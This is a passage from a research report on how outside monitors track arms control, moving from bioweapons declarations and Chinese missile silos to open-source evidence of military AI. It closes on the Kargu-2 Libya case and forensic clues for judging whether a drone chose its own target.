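The *BioWeapons Monitor* started from governments' own declarations. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged annual forms that diplomats call confidence-building measures. The current forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. Governments disagree about whether they have to file them. Participation passed half of the membership only in 2021 and reached a then-record 113 states in 2024.

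Researchers use the declarations as a baseline. If a government declares two high-containment laboratories and a scientific paper gives the address of a third, a researcher can ask the ministry why the third was not declared. The reason may be innocent, such as a clerk's mistake or a different idea of what counts as biodefence. Without the declaration, the researcher would have no discrepancy to ask about. Researchers can look for such discrepancies by comparing the declarations with journals, trade databases and satellite images, all of which have improved greatly since governments last studied verification methods together in the early 1990s.

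Outside monitors have difficulty getting hold of the declarations. Sixteen of the nineteen countries in the 2014 *BioWeapons Monitor* had filed one that year, but only Australia, the Czech Republic, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States had published theirs. The report's writers therefore had no current declaration to check for Russia or China.

Between 2016 and 2023 the number of declarations grew by about half, but the number that outsiders could read hardly changed. In 2016 about 40 per cent of the 175 members, or roughly 70, took part, and some 30 published their forms, according to Jeremias and Himmel (2016) in *Can everyone help verify the bioweapons convention?*. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, counted 104 declarations for 2023, of which 31 were public. They also interviewed 53 experts, most of them from government delegations. Several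 thought that some governments might not know their forms were restricted, because officials had made the choice years earlier and never looked at it again. Those governments might be able to make their forms public just by sending a letter.

Nobody checks whether the declarations are true. The support unit publishes participation figures but has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse what governments submit. Reading all the declarations is difficult because they arrive in six languages, and one estimate put the cost of human translation at about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's budget. Experts told Shearer and colleagues that states were unlikely to declare anything incriminating. A working group of member states has discussed stronger measures since 2023, but procedural deadlock kept it from adopting a final report in 2025, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research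 institute.

Declarations under the Mine Ban Treaty have the same weakness, but soldiers eventually lay undeclared mines in the ground, where someone finds them. A biological weapon may never leave the laboratory. Declarations about biological programmes can therefore help researchers catch a careless government or reassure them about an honest one, but they are little help against a government that lies consistently.

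### A pattern in the desert

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California and Decker Eveleth, who was about to study there, announced that China was building about 120 silos for intercontinental missiles near Yumen, in the desert of Gansu province. They identified the silos from satellite images, without a source in China or any documents, because they knew what to look for.

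Chinese builders cover each silo with a large shelter while they work on it. Analysts had already seen these shelters at a missile training area near Jilantai, with silo parts lying in the open beside them. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth, 2021) describes the same shelters at Yumen, about three kilometres apart over some 700 square miles. Older images of some sites showed a round pit before the shelter went up. Trenches, presumably for communication cables, ran from each of several probable control centres to ten silos.

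The researchers searched Planet Labs' near-daily three-metre images. Sharper satellites would not have suited the search because each of their images covers only about 30 square miles. It would take two dozen to cover the Yumen site and more than 120,000 to cover China. The three-metre images were sharp enough to show a shelter, and a hundred or more shelters at regular intervals were hard to explain as anything but missile silos. The work still took weeks, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), a reprint of the *Washington Post* story that broke the news.

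Construction had begun in March 2020, so the silos had been visible to Planet's satellites for over a year before outsiders reported them. Lewis and Eveleth first said that work had started after February 2021, then corrected themselves when they found earlier construction in older images. Other analysts were quicker once they knew the pattern. Work at a second site, near Hami, started in March 2021, and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, announced 110 silos there on 26 July. In August a US Air Force institute publicised a third site, in Inner Mongolia, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

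US officials soon confirmed the find. After the Hami announcement, US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, wrote that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along". The Pentagon's annual report on China described the three fields that November, and its 2023 edition put the total at at least 300 silos. The American military probably knew of the silos before the researchers did, but without the researchers the public would have had to take its word for it. China had neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were for missiles when the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* (2021) published close-up images of them.

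The images couldn't show how many silos would hold missiles. In the late 1970s the United States planned to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which to attack, and China has built decoy silos before. Lewis strongly suspected that China planned to move a smaller number of missiles among the silos at Yumen in a similar way, while Eveleth was neutral. In December 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields, filling about a third of the silos. That fits Lewis's suspicion, though China may not have finished loading them.

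The silos were unusually easy for outsiders to identify. They were too big to move, took many months to build, stood in an empty desert and had no civilian use. Lewis and Eveleth could therefore treat them as evidence of a missile programme without a declaration from Beijing. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from a fermenter unless someone explains what it is for.

### Marking governments that never signed

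No nuclear-armed state, including China, has joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Norwegian People's Aid, the charity that helped to test the M85 bomblet, has published the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* since 2018 to track this treaty. Its researchers assess every state's conduct against the treaty's prohibitions, whether or not the state has joined. They use "compliance" for members and "compatibility" for other states, because the treaty doesn't bind states that haven't joined.

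This approach doesn't need inspectors or declarations because much of the relevant conduct is public. Governments that rely on nuclear weapons want their enemies to know it. The researchers use the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of each arsenal's size, but a state's marks rarely depend on whether it has 300 warheads or 350. Israel is the main exception. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but the researchers, like most specialists, treat it as nuclear-armed.

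The marks are more open to dispute where a rule is vague. The treaty forbids its members to "assist, encourage or induce" others to do what it bans. The *Ban Monitor* applies this to states under American nuclear protection, so it gives poor marks to many countries that have no nuclear weapons. Those governments reject the treaty and can reply that they never agreed to the rules they are being judged by. Voters in the Netherlands, for example, can still use the publication to see which policies their government would have to change to join.

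A monitor of military AI could borrow the idea and measure every state against a proposed rule before states adopt it. But the *Ban Monitor* can do this because nobody seriously disputes which countries have nuclear weapons. A monitor of autonomous weapons would also have to determine which countries have them.

### Data centres, factories and files

A military AI programme includes some things as conspicuous as a silo and others that are easier to hide than a bacterial culture.

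| Part of the programme | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Large buildings, power supply and cooling equipment | Which programs run there, and for whom |
| Large drone factory | New halls, deliveries, sometimes finished drones | What software the drones carry |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model | Almost nothing | Whether they exist, who has copies and what they can do |
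| Control software in a weapon | Little until someone uses or captures the weapon | Which functions the crew can switch on |

Outside monitors can find data centres as easily as silos, but, as with vaccine factories, it is hard for them to tell whether the work inside is military. The same computers can train a weather model, a chatbot or a program that identifies tanks, and armed forces can rent them from commercial companies. A satellite image might help a researcher estimate how much computing a country has, but not how much of it the armed forces use.

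A drone factory is better evidence of a military purpose. Satellite images have shown the growth of the plant at Yelabuga, in Russia's Tatarstan region, where workers build the Russian version of the Shahed. But Ukrainian manufacturers, who expect missile strikes, spread much of their assembly among small workshops that look like ordinary buildings.

Counting copies of model weights would be as futile as counting bacteria, because an engineer can copy the weights onto a portable drive in minutes and one surviving copy is enough to make more. Governments also do not exchange annual declarations about military AI, so a researcher who discovers a new laboratory or contract has no declaration to compare it with.

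The Yumen discovery suggests a starting point for tracking military AI. Lewis and Eveleth recognised the shelters because analysts had seen the same shelters next to silo parts at Jilantai. Researchers on military AI need similar cases where a hidden function and its outward sign appear together, such as a manufacturer's brochure that links a particular camera and processor to automatic target selection. Such a sign would be less reliable than a shelter, because a drone's software can change while the drone looks the same.

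## What can outsiders learn about military AI before it is used?

An armed force that wants a new AI system usually has to request money, find a supplier and test what it buys. The supplier may also advertise the system to other buyers. These steps can leave public records years before anyone uses the system in a war. The records are good evidence of what armed forces want and whom they pay, but they seldom show whether a system works.

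### Budgets

Governments with open budgets ask for money before they spend it, so budget documents can give the earliest sign of a programme. The US Army's budget for robotics rose from $20 million in 2014 to $171 million in 2018 and $379 million in 2021, according to *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a survey of ten weapons for campaigners against autonomous weapons. The Army was clearly giving robots more priority, but these totals don't show how many of the robots would carry weapons or choose targets.

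Researchers also have to decide which spending counts as AI. For 2020, analyses put the Pentagon's AI spending at between $800 million and $1.3 billion, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The highest combined total is nearly twice the lowest, even though the Pentagon publishes far more detail than most defence ministries. These figures appear in *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study of Chinese military purchasing by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

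China's official defence budget at the time was $209 billion, of which about $86 billion went to equipment. The government did not break down the equipment money further, so the CSET researchers used contract notices.

### Chinese contract notices

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises many of its purchases so that companies can bid. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. They focused on 18,354 public announcements of equipment contracts, for items ranging from toilet seats to armed drones. They searched the contract names for fourteen words and phrases, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. After closer reading they removed 180, such as those where "learning" referred to military education rather than machine learning.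 That left 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy, 1.9 per cent of the 18,354.

The researchers sorted these contracts by purpose and, as CSET later mentioned, checked the sorting with an AI research assistant. The largest group, 121 contracts, concerned vehicles. Nearly all the vehicle notices used the word "intelligent" without making clear what made the vehicles intelligent, and the researchers had trouble telling remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones.

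CSET concluded that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and called this a minimum because the most expensive projects are likely to be secret. The figure matches 1.9 per cent of the $86 billion equipment budget. But 1.9 per cent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value, and AI contracts may be smaller than average. The 205 AI contracts that listed a price averaged $240,000, or about $49 million in total. The estimate therefore assumes that secret spending resembles public purchasing, and the true figure could be lower or higher. An earlier CSET study, which used other documents, put Chinese military spending on AI research in 2018 at no more than about $2.7 billion, so the order of magnitude is plausible.

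In a second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, this time doing most of the sorting by computer. One test searched each project's title for keywords, and a language model separately checked whether the notice fitted the researchers' definition of AI. The researchers accepted the result when the two agreed, and a person decided when they disagreed. The keywords included "software", "server" and "data", so a contract for ordinary office servers could pass the first test. If the language model also misclassified it as AI, the notice could be accepted without anyone checking it.

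The study identified 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract. Among the 338 that had won two or more, nearly three-quarters were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. The army can use public notices to reach suppliers it doesn't already know, while long-standing suppliers can get secret or invitation-only contracts. Newcomers therefore probably have a smaller share of all Chinese military AI work than of the publicly announced contracts.

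The number of notices grew from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 per cent, but it's 20. Comparing the two studies would suggest much faster growth, from about 43 notices a month in 2020 to 119 in 2023 and 2024, but some of that increase must come from the second study's much longer list of keywords.

An award notice often gives little more than the winner and the price, whereas a request for proposals describes what the army wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others were for software to recognise people by their walk, or to make and detect deepfakes. Many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests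 that the PLA was paying for prototypes. The researchers found no request for a major weapon system and could not tell how well any of the products worked.

| Study | Documents | AI-related notices | How the researchers sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 | Contract awards, April–November 2020 | 343 | Fourteen keywords, then people removed false matches |
| McFaul and colleagues, 2025 | Contract awards, 2023–2024 | 2,857 | Keywords and a language model, with a person to settle disagreements |
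| Probasco and colleagues, 2026 | Requests for proposals, 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 | Keywords and a language model, then people read a large subset |

Other groups have read Chinese notices too. A Reuters review, printed in the Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen 2025 PLA tenders that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival from Alibaba. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* drew on dozens of documents that named DeepSeek. The totals differ, but separate teams noticed the same pattern, so it probably doesn't result from one group's choice of keywords.

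Researchers also choose which notices to highlight. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes requests for DeepSeek software to help control groups of unmanned vehicles and for Nvidia chips that the United States restricts. These examples support tighter export controls, which a congressional committee was due to discuss just after the paper came out in April 2026. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the notices don't show how many American chips the PLA uses.

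The 2021 team put its raw contract data online, so a sceptic can repeat the count. The 2026 study is hard to check this way. The requests are no longer accessible online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents, partly because the documents are sensitive. They invite readers with questions to contact them, but don't say who removed the requests.

### Patents and papers

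Patents and scientific papers can appear long before a contract, and they usually give more technical detail. Kayser reports that American applicants received 26 per cent of the world's military robotics patents between 2005 and 2015, Chinese applicants 25 per cent and Russian applicants 17 per cent. China had received the most each year since 2016. But a patent doesn't commit anyone to building the invention, and governments can keep sensitive patents secret. Patent totals also depend on how much universities and companies gain from filing.

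Papers are more useful for finding out what researchers are working on and what worries them. According to CSET, laboratories linked to the Chinese military were studying how AI could recognise targets and control fire, while some PLA officers had serious reservations about autonomous weapons. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* uses Chinese journal articles to examine the technical barriers that the country's experts see, which a company's brochure would be unlikely to mention.

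Outsiders have difficulty connecting a paper to a weapon. A paper may report only a simulation, and a university team may never hear whether the army adopted its idea. Reuters sent questions to the universities and defence companies behind the patents and papers it had reviewed, and none replied.

### Brochures and arms fairs

Arms makers announce products earlier than armies do because they need buyers. At an arms fair, a researcher can photograph a drone, note its cameras, collect a brochure and ask the sales staff what the operator has to do. Researchers can also track a product from the date it first appears. The Australian company DefendTex, for example, showed its Drone 40, a small drone that soldiers fire from a grenade launcher, at an army event in 2016. British forces later used it for surveillance in Mali. Someone who had recorded the 2016 event would have known that the drone could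 also carry an explosive.

Sales material is much less reliable about autonomy. Kayser notes that some companies use the word to sound innovative, while others stress human decisions because of the public debate about these weapons. The Chinese company Ziyan, for example, has said that its Blowfish helicopter drones engage the target "autonomously in a coordinated manner" once they receive an order to attack. That description could apply to drones ordered to attack one particular truck or to drones allowed to attack whatever they find, which are very different weapons.

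DefendTex's chief executive reportedly said that the Drone 40 would never attack without human confirmation. This is a promise about the product's design, which a software update could change. Researchers should still record the statement and its date, because later evidence may contradict it.

### Lists of weapons, and one entry checked

SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) was an early attempt to organise this information, based partly on a dataset of military systems. It treated moving, finding targets, gathering intelligence and working with other machines as separate functions, and examined types of weapon including air defences, robotic sentry guns and loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find something to attack). SIPRI's *Mapping the Innovation* covered the state agencies, universities and companies behind the research. Both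 are now mainly useful as history, but separating the functions is still good practice, because a boat that steers itself doesn't necessarily choose what to shoot.

Campaigners run newer databases. Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, started work in 2021. It covers existing or announced weapons with features that "might be informative" about autonomy, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring*. Its weapons database opened in 2023 and had 25 entries by the end of that year. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary* (2023) says that not all the entries are autonomous weapons and that the extent of the autonomy manufacturers claim is often unclear.

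The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a treaty, runs a database called Autonomous Weapons Watch. According to its campaign page, *Take Action*, the database covers "the most concerning" weapons. That criterion is subjective, so two researchers could easily produce different lists. The institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) took its cover pictures from the database, including one of the Seagull, an unmanned boat from the Israeli company Elbit. Three years earlier, Kayser had described the Seagull as steering itself, with everything else, including its machine gun, under remote control. Elbit may have changed the boat since, but a diplomat who saw only the cover might assume that it chose its own targets.

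Kayser's entry on the Mini Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, shows how a database can obscure the source of a claim. The weapon's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, says that a person approves each strike and can stop an attack until the last moment, but it also suggests that the weapon can operate in a "fully autonomous" mode. Kayser says it's unclear what this mode involves, but that it most likely means attacking without human approval. In the entry's summary line, Kayser writes only that the weapon is "reported" to have such a mode. Someone who copied that line into a spreadsheet might think that an independent observer, rather than the manufacturer, had reported it.

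The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor of AI incidents that uses software to summarise press coverage. One entry, *Turkey's STM KARGU AI Drone Secures First Armor-Piercing Export Deal* (2025), says that the Kargu, a small Turkish loitering munition, uses AI to detect targets and showed "pinpoint accuracy" in tests. It also describes the maker's first export contract as "covering over ten countries across three continents". A single contract with more than ten countries would be odd, so the software may have merged two claims.

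The claim about accuracy probably began with the manufacturer, STM, since outsiders don't normally see the results of such tests. *Slippery Slope* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes an earlier STM statement that the Kargu can "autonomously fire-and-forget" after someone enters a target. If a person does choose the target, the Pentagon would class that as semi-autonomous. This evidence therefore supports an entry saying that STM advertises AI target detection, but not one saying that the Kargu selects its own targets. Sales material also can't establish whether a Kargu has done so in combat.

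### Freedom-of-information requests

Anyone, including a foreigner, can request US federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and Britain has a similar law. Requests can uncover material that companies would not advertise, such as training manuals and review board minutes.

Agencies can withhold classified information and trade secrets, which include much of what researchers want to know about military AI. Both laws set a basic deadline of 20 working days, but difficult requests can take years, by which time the software may have changed. Narrow requests for unclassified facts are more likely to succeed. For example, a researcher could ask how many weapons senior officials had reviewed under Directive 3000.09, since the total would reveal little about any one weapon. Even a refusal can be useful, because it usually confirms that the document exists, though sometimes the agency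 will neither confirm nor deny that it has any such record.

### Staff protests and the Anthropic dispute

Employees sometimes reveal military work that their company has kept quiet. In 2018 Google staff protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Staff know what their own team is building, but they may never learn what the customer does with it. Those who speak out can lose their jobs, or face prosecution if they disclose classified information.

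A dispute between a company and a defence ministry can make more information public because both sides want public support. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to permit "all lawful use" of its systems. Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and its competitor OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract. Munro and Hehir (2026) describe the dispute for the Future of Life Institute in *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, so their account comes from campaigners with their own position.

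Without the dispute, outsiders might not have learned which clause the Pentagon wanted or what Anthropic objected to. Its objections were narrower than many headlines suggested. According to Munro and Hehir, Anthropic considered fully autonomous weapons too unreliable for now but did not rule them out permanently. It also did not object to its models helping with automated targeting or recommending decisions. Bloomberg reported that the company had entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms.

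Munro and Hehir read OpenAI's contract, as amended on 3 March, as permitting any autonomous weapon that the law allows. That could include many weapons, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They urged refusal of the Pentagon's demands for permission to use "our models", which suggests that the Pentagon had sought similar terms from their employers.

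The dispute revealed much less about what soldiers had done with the software. US forces had reportedly used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not publicly given his views on them by early April. The lawsuit might produce sworn statements, although a judge can keep sensitive ones secret. Both companies had commercial reasons to present themselves well. Claude rose from 131st place to first in Apple's app store over a weekend, while OpenAI faced a boycott. A company that quietly accepts the Pentagon's terms may leave no comparable record, so disputes reveal most about the companies that object.

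### Data centres

Researchers can estimate a data centre's computing power from satellite images by counting the cooling units outside, because nearly all the electricity that computer chips use turns into heat. If the units can remove 100 megawatts of heat and each AI chip, with its share of surrounding equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts, the building could run at most about 67,000 chips. It may hold far fewer if some halls are empty or the operator has installed spare cooling. In more open countries, planning documents and applications for grid connections can narrow the estimate.

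None of this shows who is using the chips. McFaul and Bresnick report, for example, that in July 2024 a PLA unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's AI chips. A core-hour is one processor core working for an hour.

Some military purchases are also too small for a satellite to detect. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which would fit in a single cabinet, to help model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. Military units can also use models that civilian companies have already trained, as the requests for DeepSeek show. Data-centre estimates are therefore most useful for setting an upper limit on how much AI a country can train or run on its own territory.

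### Why some countries look busier than others

A country that publishes more about its military AI will seem to be doing more. American budgets, freedom of information requests and lawsuits expose programmes that would leave little public trace in Russia. China publishes no detailed equipment budget, but it has advertised thousands of AI purchases to attract new suppliers. American analysts have put great effort into studying China's purchase notices, so a count of published studies would partly reflect the US government's concerns.

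Secrecy also affects some stages of a project more than others. In the 2020 collection, about a quarter of all notices were confidential or secret. The proportion was about 12 per cent for contract awards but 52 per cent for notices of requirements, in which the army states what it needs. Outsiders therefore know less about the army's plans, which they would most like to see early, than about the contracts it has awarded.

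Changes in access can also look like changes in activity. Suppose an army signs 1,000 AI contracts one year and publishes 30 per cent of them, then signs 1,200 the next year and publishes 20 per cent. Researchers would see the number fall from 300 to 240 while the real total rose by a fifth. This is a practical problem now that the PLA requests have disappeared. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, also suspended foreign access to some of its collections, including dissertations and conference papers.

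Researchers can save each notice on the day it appears, with its web address and a hash. If the army later removes the page, they will still have a copy that others can check, but they can't recover a notice they never saw.

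## Can an outsider tell whether a weapon chose its own target?

Brochures for the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, show only what its maker says it can do. In 2021, a panel of UN experts appeared to have found that Kargus had picked their own targets in a war.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the spring of 2020, Turkey was helping Libya's UN-recognised government drive Khalifa Haftar's forces away from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo on the country, reported that either armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. The panel added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

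The passage does not describe any particular attack. It gives no place or death toll, and the "or" leaves open whether a Kargu or a piloted drone hit a given convoy. The annex on the Kargu-2 is only an infographic. The panel cites no source for its statement about the programming. Trimble wrote in *UN*, an *Aviation Week* article, that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source, but that footnote comes after the next sentence, which is about jamming.

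Even the date of the attack is uncertain. Many news stories put it in March 2020, when the government announced its offensive. According to its list of embargo breaches, the panel identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020. The drones may have arrived earlier, but the panel gave no evidence that they were in use in March.

The headlines were about the Kargu, but the same list includes a weapon that routinely finds its own targets. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours and dives on any anti-aircraft radar it detects. The panel identified the transfer of a Harpy to the government's side in April 2020, and Haftar's forces lost several Pantsirs, Russian-made anti-aircraft systems that use radar. Harpies may have destroyed some of them. But some crews had switched to cameras to avoid jamming, and a Harpy could not have found a Pantsir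 whose radar was off.

The passage went almost unnoticed until late May 2021, when the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn wrote about it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be a first. In its story, National Public Radio also explained that the panel had not explicitly said such a weapon killed anyone. But Connecticut Public (2021) ran that story under a headline about a "first battlefield killing", and WRVO (2021) under one about a drone "with a mind of its own".

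Other accounts left out part of the panel's sentence. Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* reproduces a CNET story that quoted the sentence without the words about piloted drones. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* replaces the same words with an ellipsis and announces that the UN had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons. Readers of either version would not have known that the panel had also named piloted drones as a possible source of the attacks.

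James Vincent's article in *The Verge* was one of the more sceptical accounts. Rešlová reprints it in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the ICRC. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, told Vincent that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald also noted that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to say what killed any particular soldier. Vincent mistakenly applied the words "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces in general. In the panel's text they seem to refer to the Pantsirs.

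Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency, denied the story. He said a person always gives the final order and also controls the flight to the target, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He added that Turkey had the technology to field an autonomous version. According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive said an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks. Both men had an interest in selling weapons and in playing down an alleged embargo breach. Demir was also describing the procedures of the Turkish armed forces, while the panel was writing about an offensive by Libyan government forces with Turkish support, so his answer doesn't settle what a Libyan crew might have done.

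Kallenborn wrote in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021) that the drone was capable of attacking people autonomously, but that it was unclear whether anyone had used it that way. This still seems right, though the claim about capability is a little too confident, since much of what outsiders knew about the autonomous mode came from STM, the drone's manufacturer.

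### A mode in the software

More technical detail might not have settled the Libyan case. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* notes that Kargus that only locked on to a target and followed it would be much like heat-seeking missiles. Kargus that could carry out every step of a strike and tell many kinds of target apart would look the same from the ground, but they would fit most definitions of an autonomous weapon.

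A monitor might establish from a manual that a drone has a search-and-attack mode, but showing that a crew used it takes evidence from a particular attack. Official inspectors would have trouble too, because the same drone can attack under remote control or on its own, depending on its control software, as Altmann explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). An army could show inspectors software with no autonomous mode, then upload another version after they left. Altmann concludes that checking in advance is "virtually impossible".

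The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argued in 2020 that, for this reason, campaigners should not model their effort on the landmine ban. Landmines are recognisable objects with recognisable effects, as are blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995. But engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, and a crew may use it for some tasks and not others. A surgeon can often tell that a mine took off a patient's foot, but a drone causes the same wound whether a person or software chose the target. An autonomous attack may also hit only soldiers, so it does not necessarily break the existing laws of war.

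Rosert and Sauer, writing about how to win a treaty, recommended that campaigners ask states to accept a duty to keep people in control rather than a ban on a category of weapons. Their argument poses at least as big a problem for monitors as for campaigners. The Landmine Monitor can ask a hospital how many mine victims it treated last month, but no hospital could count the victims of autonomous attacks.

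The Mine Ban Treaty forbids the MON-50 mine only if a soldier fits it with a tripwire. The ban on laser weapons covers only those designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept their laser rangefinders. States can therefore agree to ban one use of a technology and keep the others. But these examples are more useful for writing a rule than for checking compliance with one that depends on a software setting.

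Altmann offers a better reply, and it fits the kind of rule that Rosert and Sauer prefer. If states had to keep a person in control of every attack, an international body could later ask them to prove that they had done so, using sealed records their forces made at the time. Witnesses and online material would help that body choose which attacks to ask about. No state has such a duty yet, so for now outsiders must rely on the evidence an attack leaves behind.

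States could also write rules that depend less on software. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and keeping the others away from places where civilians are present. Outsiders are good at finding out who was near an explosion, but they would still have to show that the weapon was autonomous before saying the attack broke the rule.

### Kallenborn's clues

Post-hoc verification means using wreckage, data and footage from an attack to judge whether it broke a rule. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that this suits autonomous weapons better than inspecting factories does. A nuclear programme needs centrifuges, which inspectors can find, but building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built automatic paintball guns at home. Armies also lose huge numbers of drones, so investigators have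 plenty to examine. The essay draws on *Sherlock Drone*, a journal article by Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta.

The first clue is how quickly the weapon reacts. A pilot has to wait for the video to arrive, recognise the target and move a control, so a weapon that reacts much faster than that is probably not waiting for a person. But an observer can measure the reaction time only by knowing when the target came into the drone's view, and a bystander's phone usually records just the last few seconds of the flight. A sudden swerve at the end may also come from software following a truck that the pilot marked earlier. A slow attack doesn't show that a person chose the target, because an autonomous drone can circle for an hour before it attacks. Reaction time is more useful for judging gun defences against incoming missiles, where a radar may record both the approach and the shot. Many of those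 defences have an openly acknowledged automatic mode, and Altmann would exempt them from a ban.

The size of an attack can also be a clue. One person can't fly a hundred drones by hand, so a large, coordinated attack suggests that software is helping to control them. However, an outsider can count drones in a video but not operators, who may be in another town, and the drones may be following routes programmed before launch. Kallenborn therefore gives weight to drones that change their behaviour when something unexpected happens. Altmann would look for a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could manage. Even then, drones that steer themselves may not be choosing what to hit, because the software may be assigning targets from a list that a person approved.

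Data from a recovered drone can be much stronger evidence because they may record what happened in a particular attack. Suppose a flight log shows that a drone lost contact with its pilot at 14:02:10, its software first marked an object as "vehicle" at 14:02:45, and it dived five seconds later. Nobody could have chosen that vehicle through the link. If the pilot had marked it at 14:02:05, before losing contact, the same dive would be ordinary last-moment guidance.

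Such logs are hard to get. The warhead may destroy the memory, and Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Investigators can compare a common commercial drone's memory with known examples, but no such examples exist for most military models. Whoever recovers the drone could also alter the files before anyone records a hash.

Processors are easier to find, because investigators already photograph and trace the chips in wreckage. Kallenborn says that an AI chip is not conclusive evidence of autonomy. This is clearly correct, since a drone may need such a chip to navigate by camera or to stay locked on to a target that a person chose. Kallenborn also says that the lack of a chip is strong evidence against autonomy, but this is true only of drones that recognise targets in images, since the Harpy was homing on radars long before AI chips existed.

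Kallenborn also regards a drone's inability to receive remote commands as strong evidence of autonomy. This is the most useful physical clue, but investigators have to check for every kind of link. Both sides in Ukraine now control drones through optical fibre, a hair-thin cable that unwinds behind the aircraft and carries the video and the pilot's commands. Such a drone may have no radio receiver even though a person steers it into the target. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* notes that jamming affects neither fibre-guided nor autonomous drones, so surviving heavy jamming doesn't distinguish them. Investigators would have to look for the spool, the optical connector or fibre on the ground.

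A drone without any communications link may still be attacking a target that a person chose. It might be flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch, as many long-range drones do. If investigators find no antenna, it may have been blown off.

Official documents and statements can make a claim that a weapon chose its own target more or less plausible. An army that regularly uses autonomous attack has to train crews for it, write instructions and assign responsibility, and some evidence of this may leak or appear in contracts. Intercepted orders would be stronger evidence, but governments hold most of them.

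### An example with invented numbers

Kallenborn doesn't assign numbers to the clues, so the figures below are invented. They illustrate how two weak or ambiguous clues can add up to a strong case, and how easily that case can weaken.

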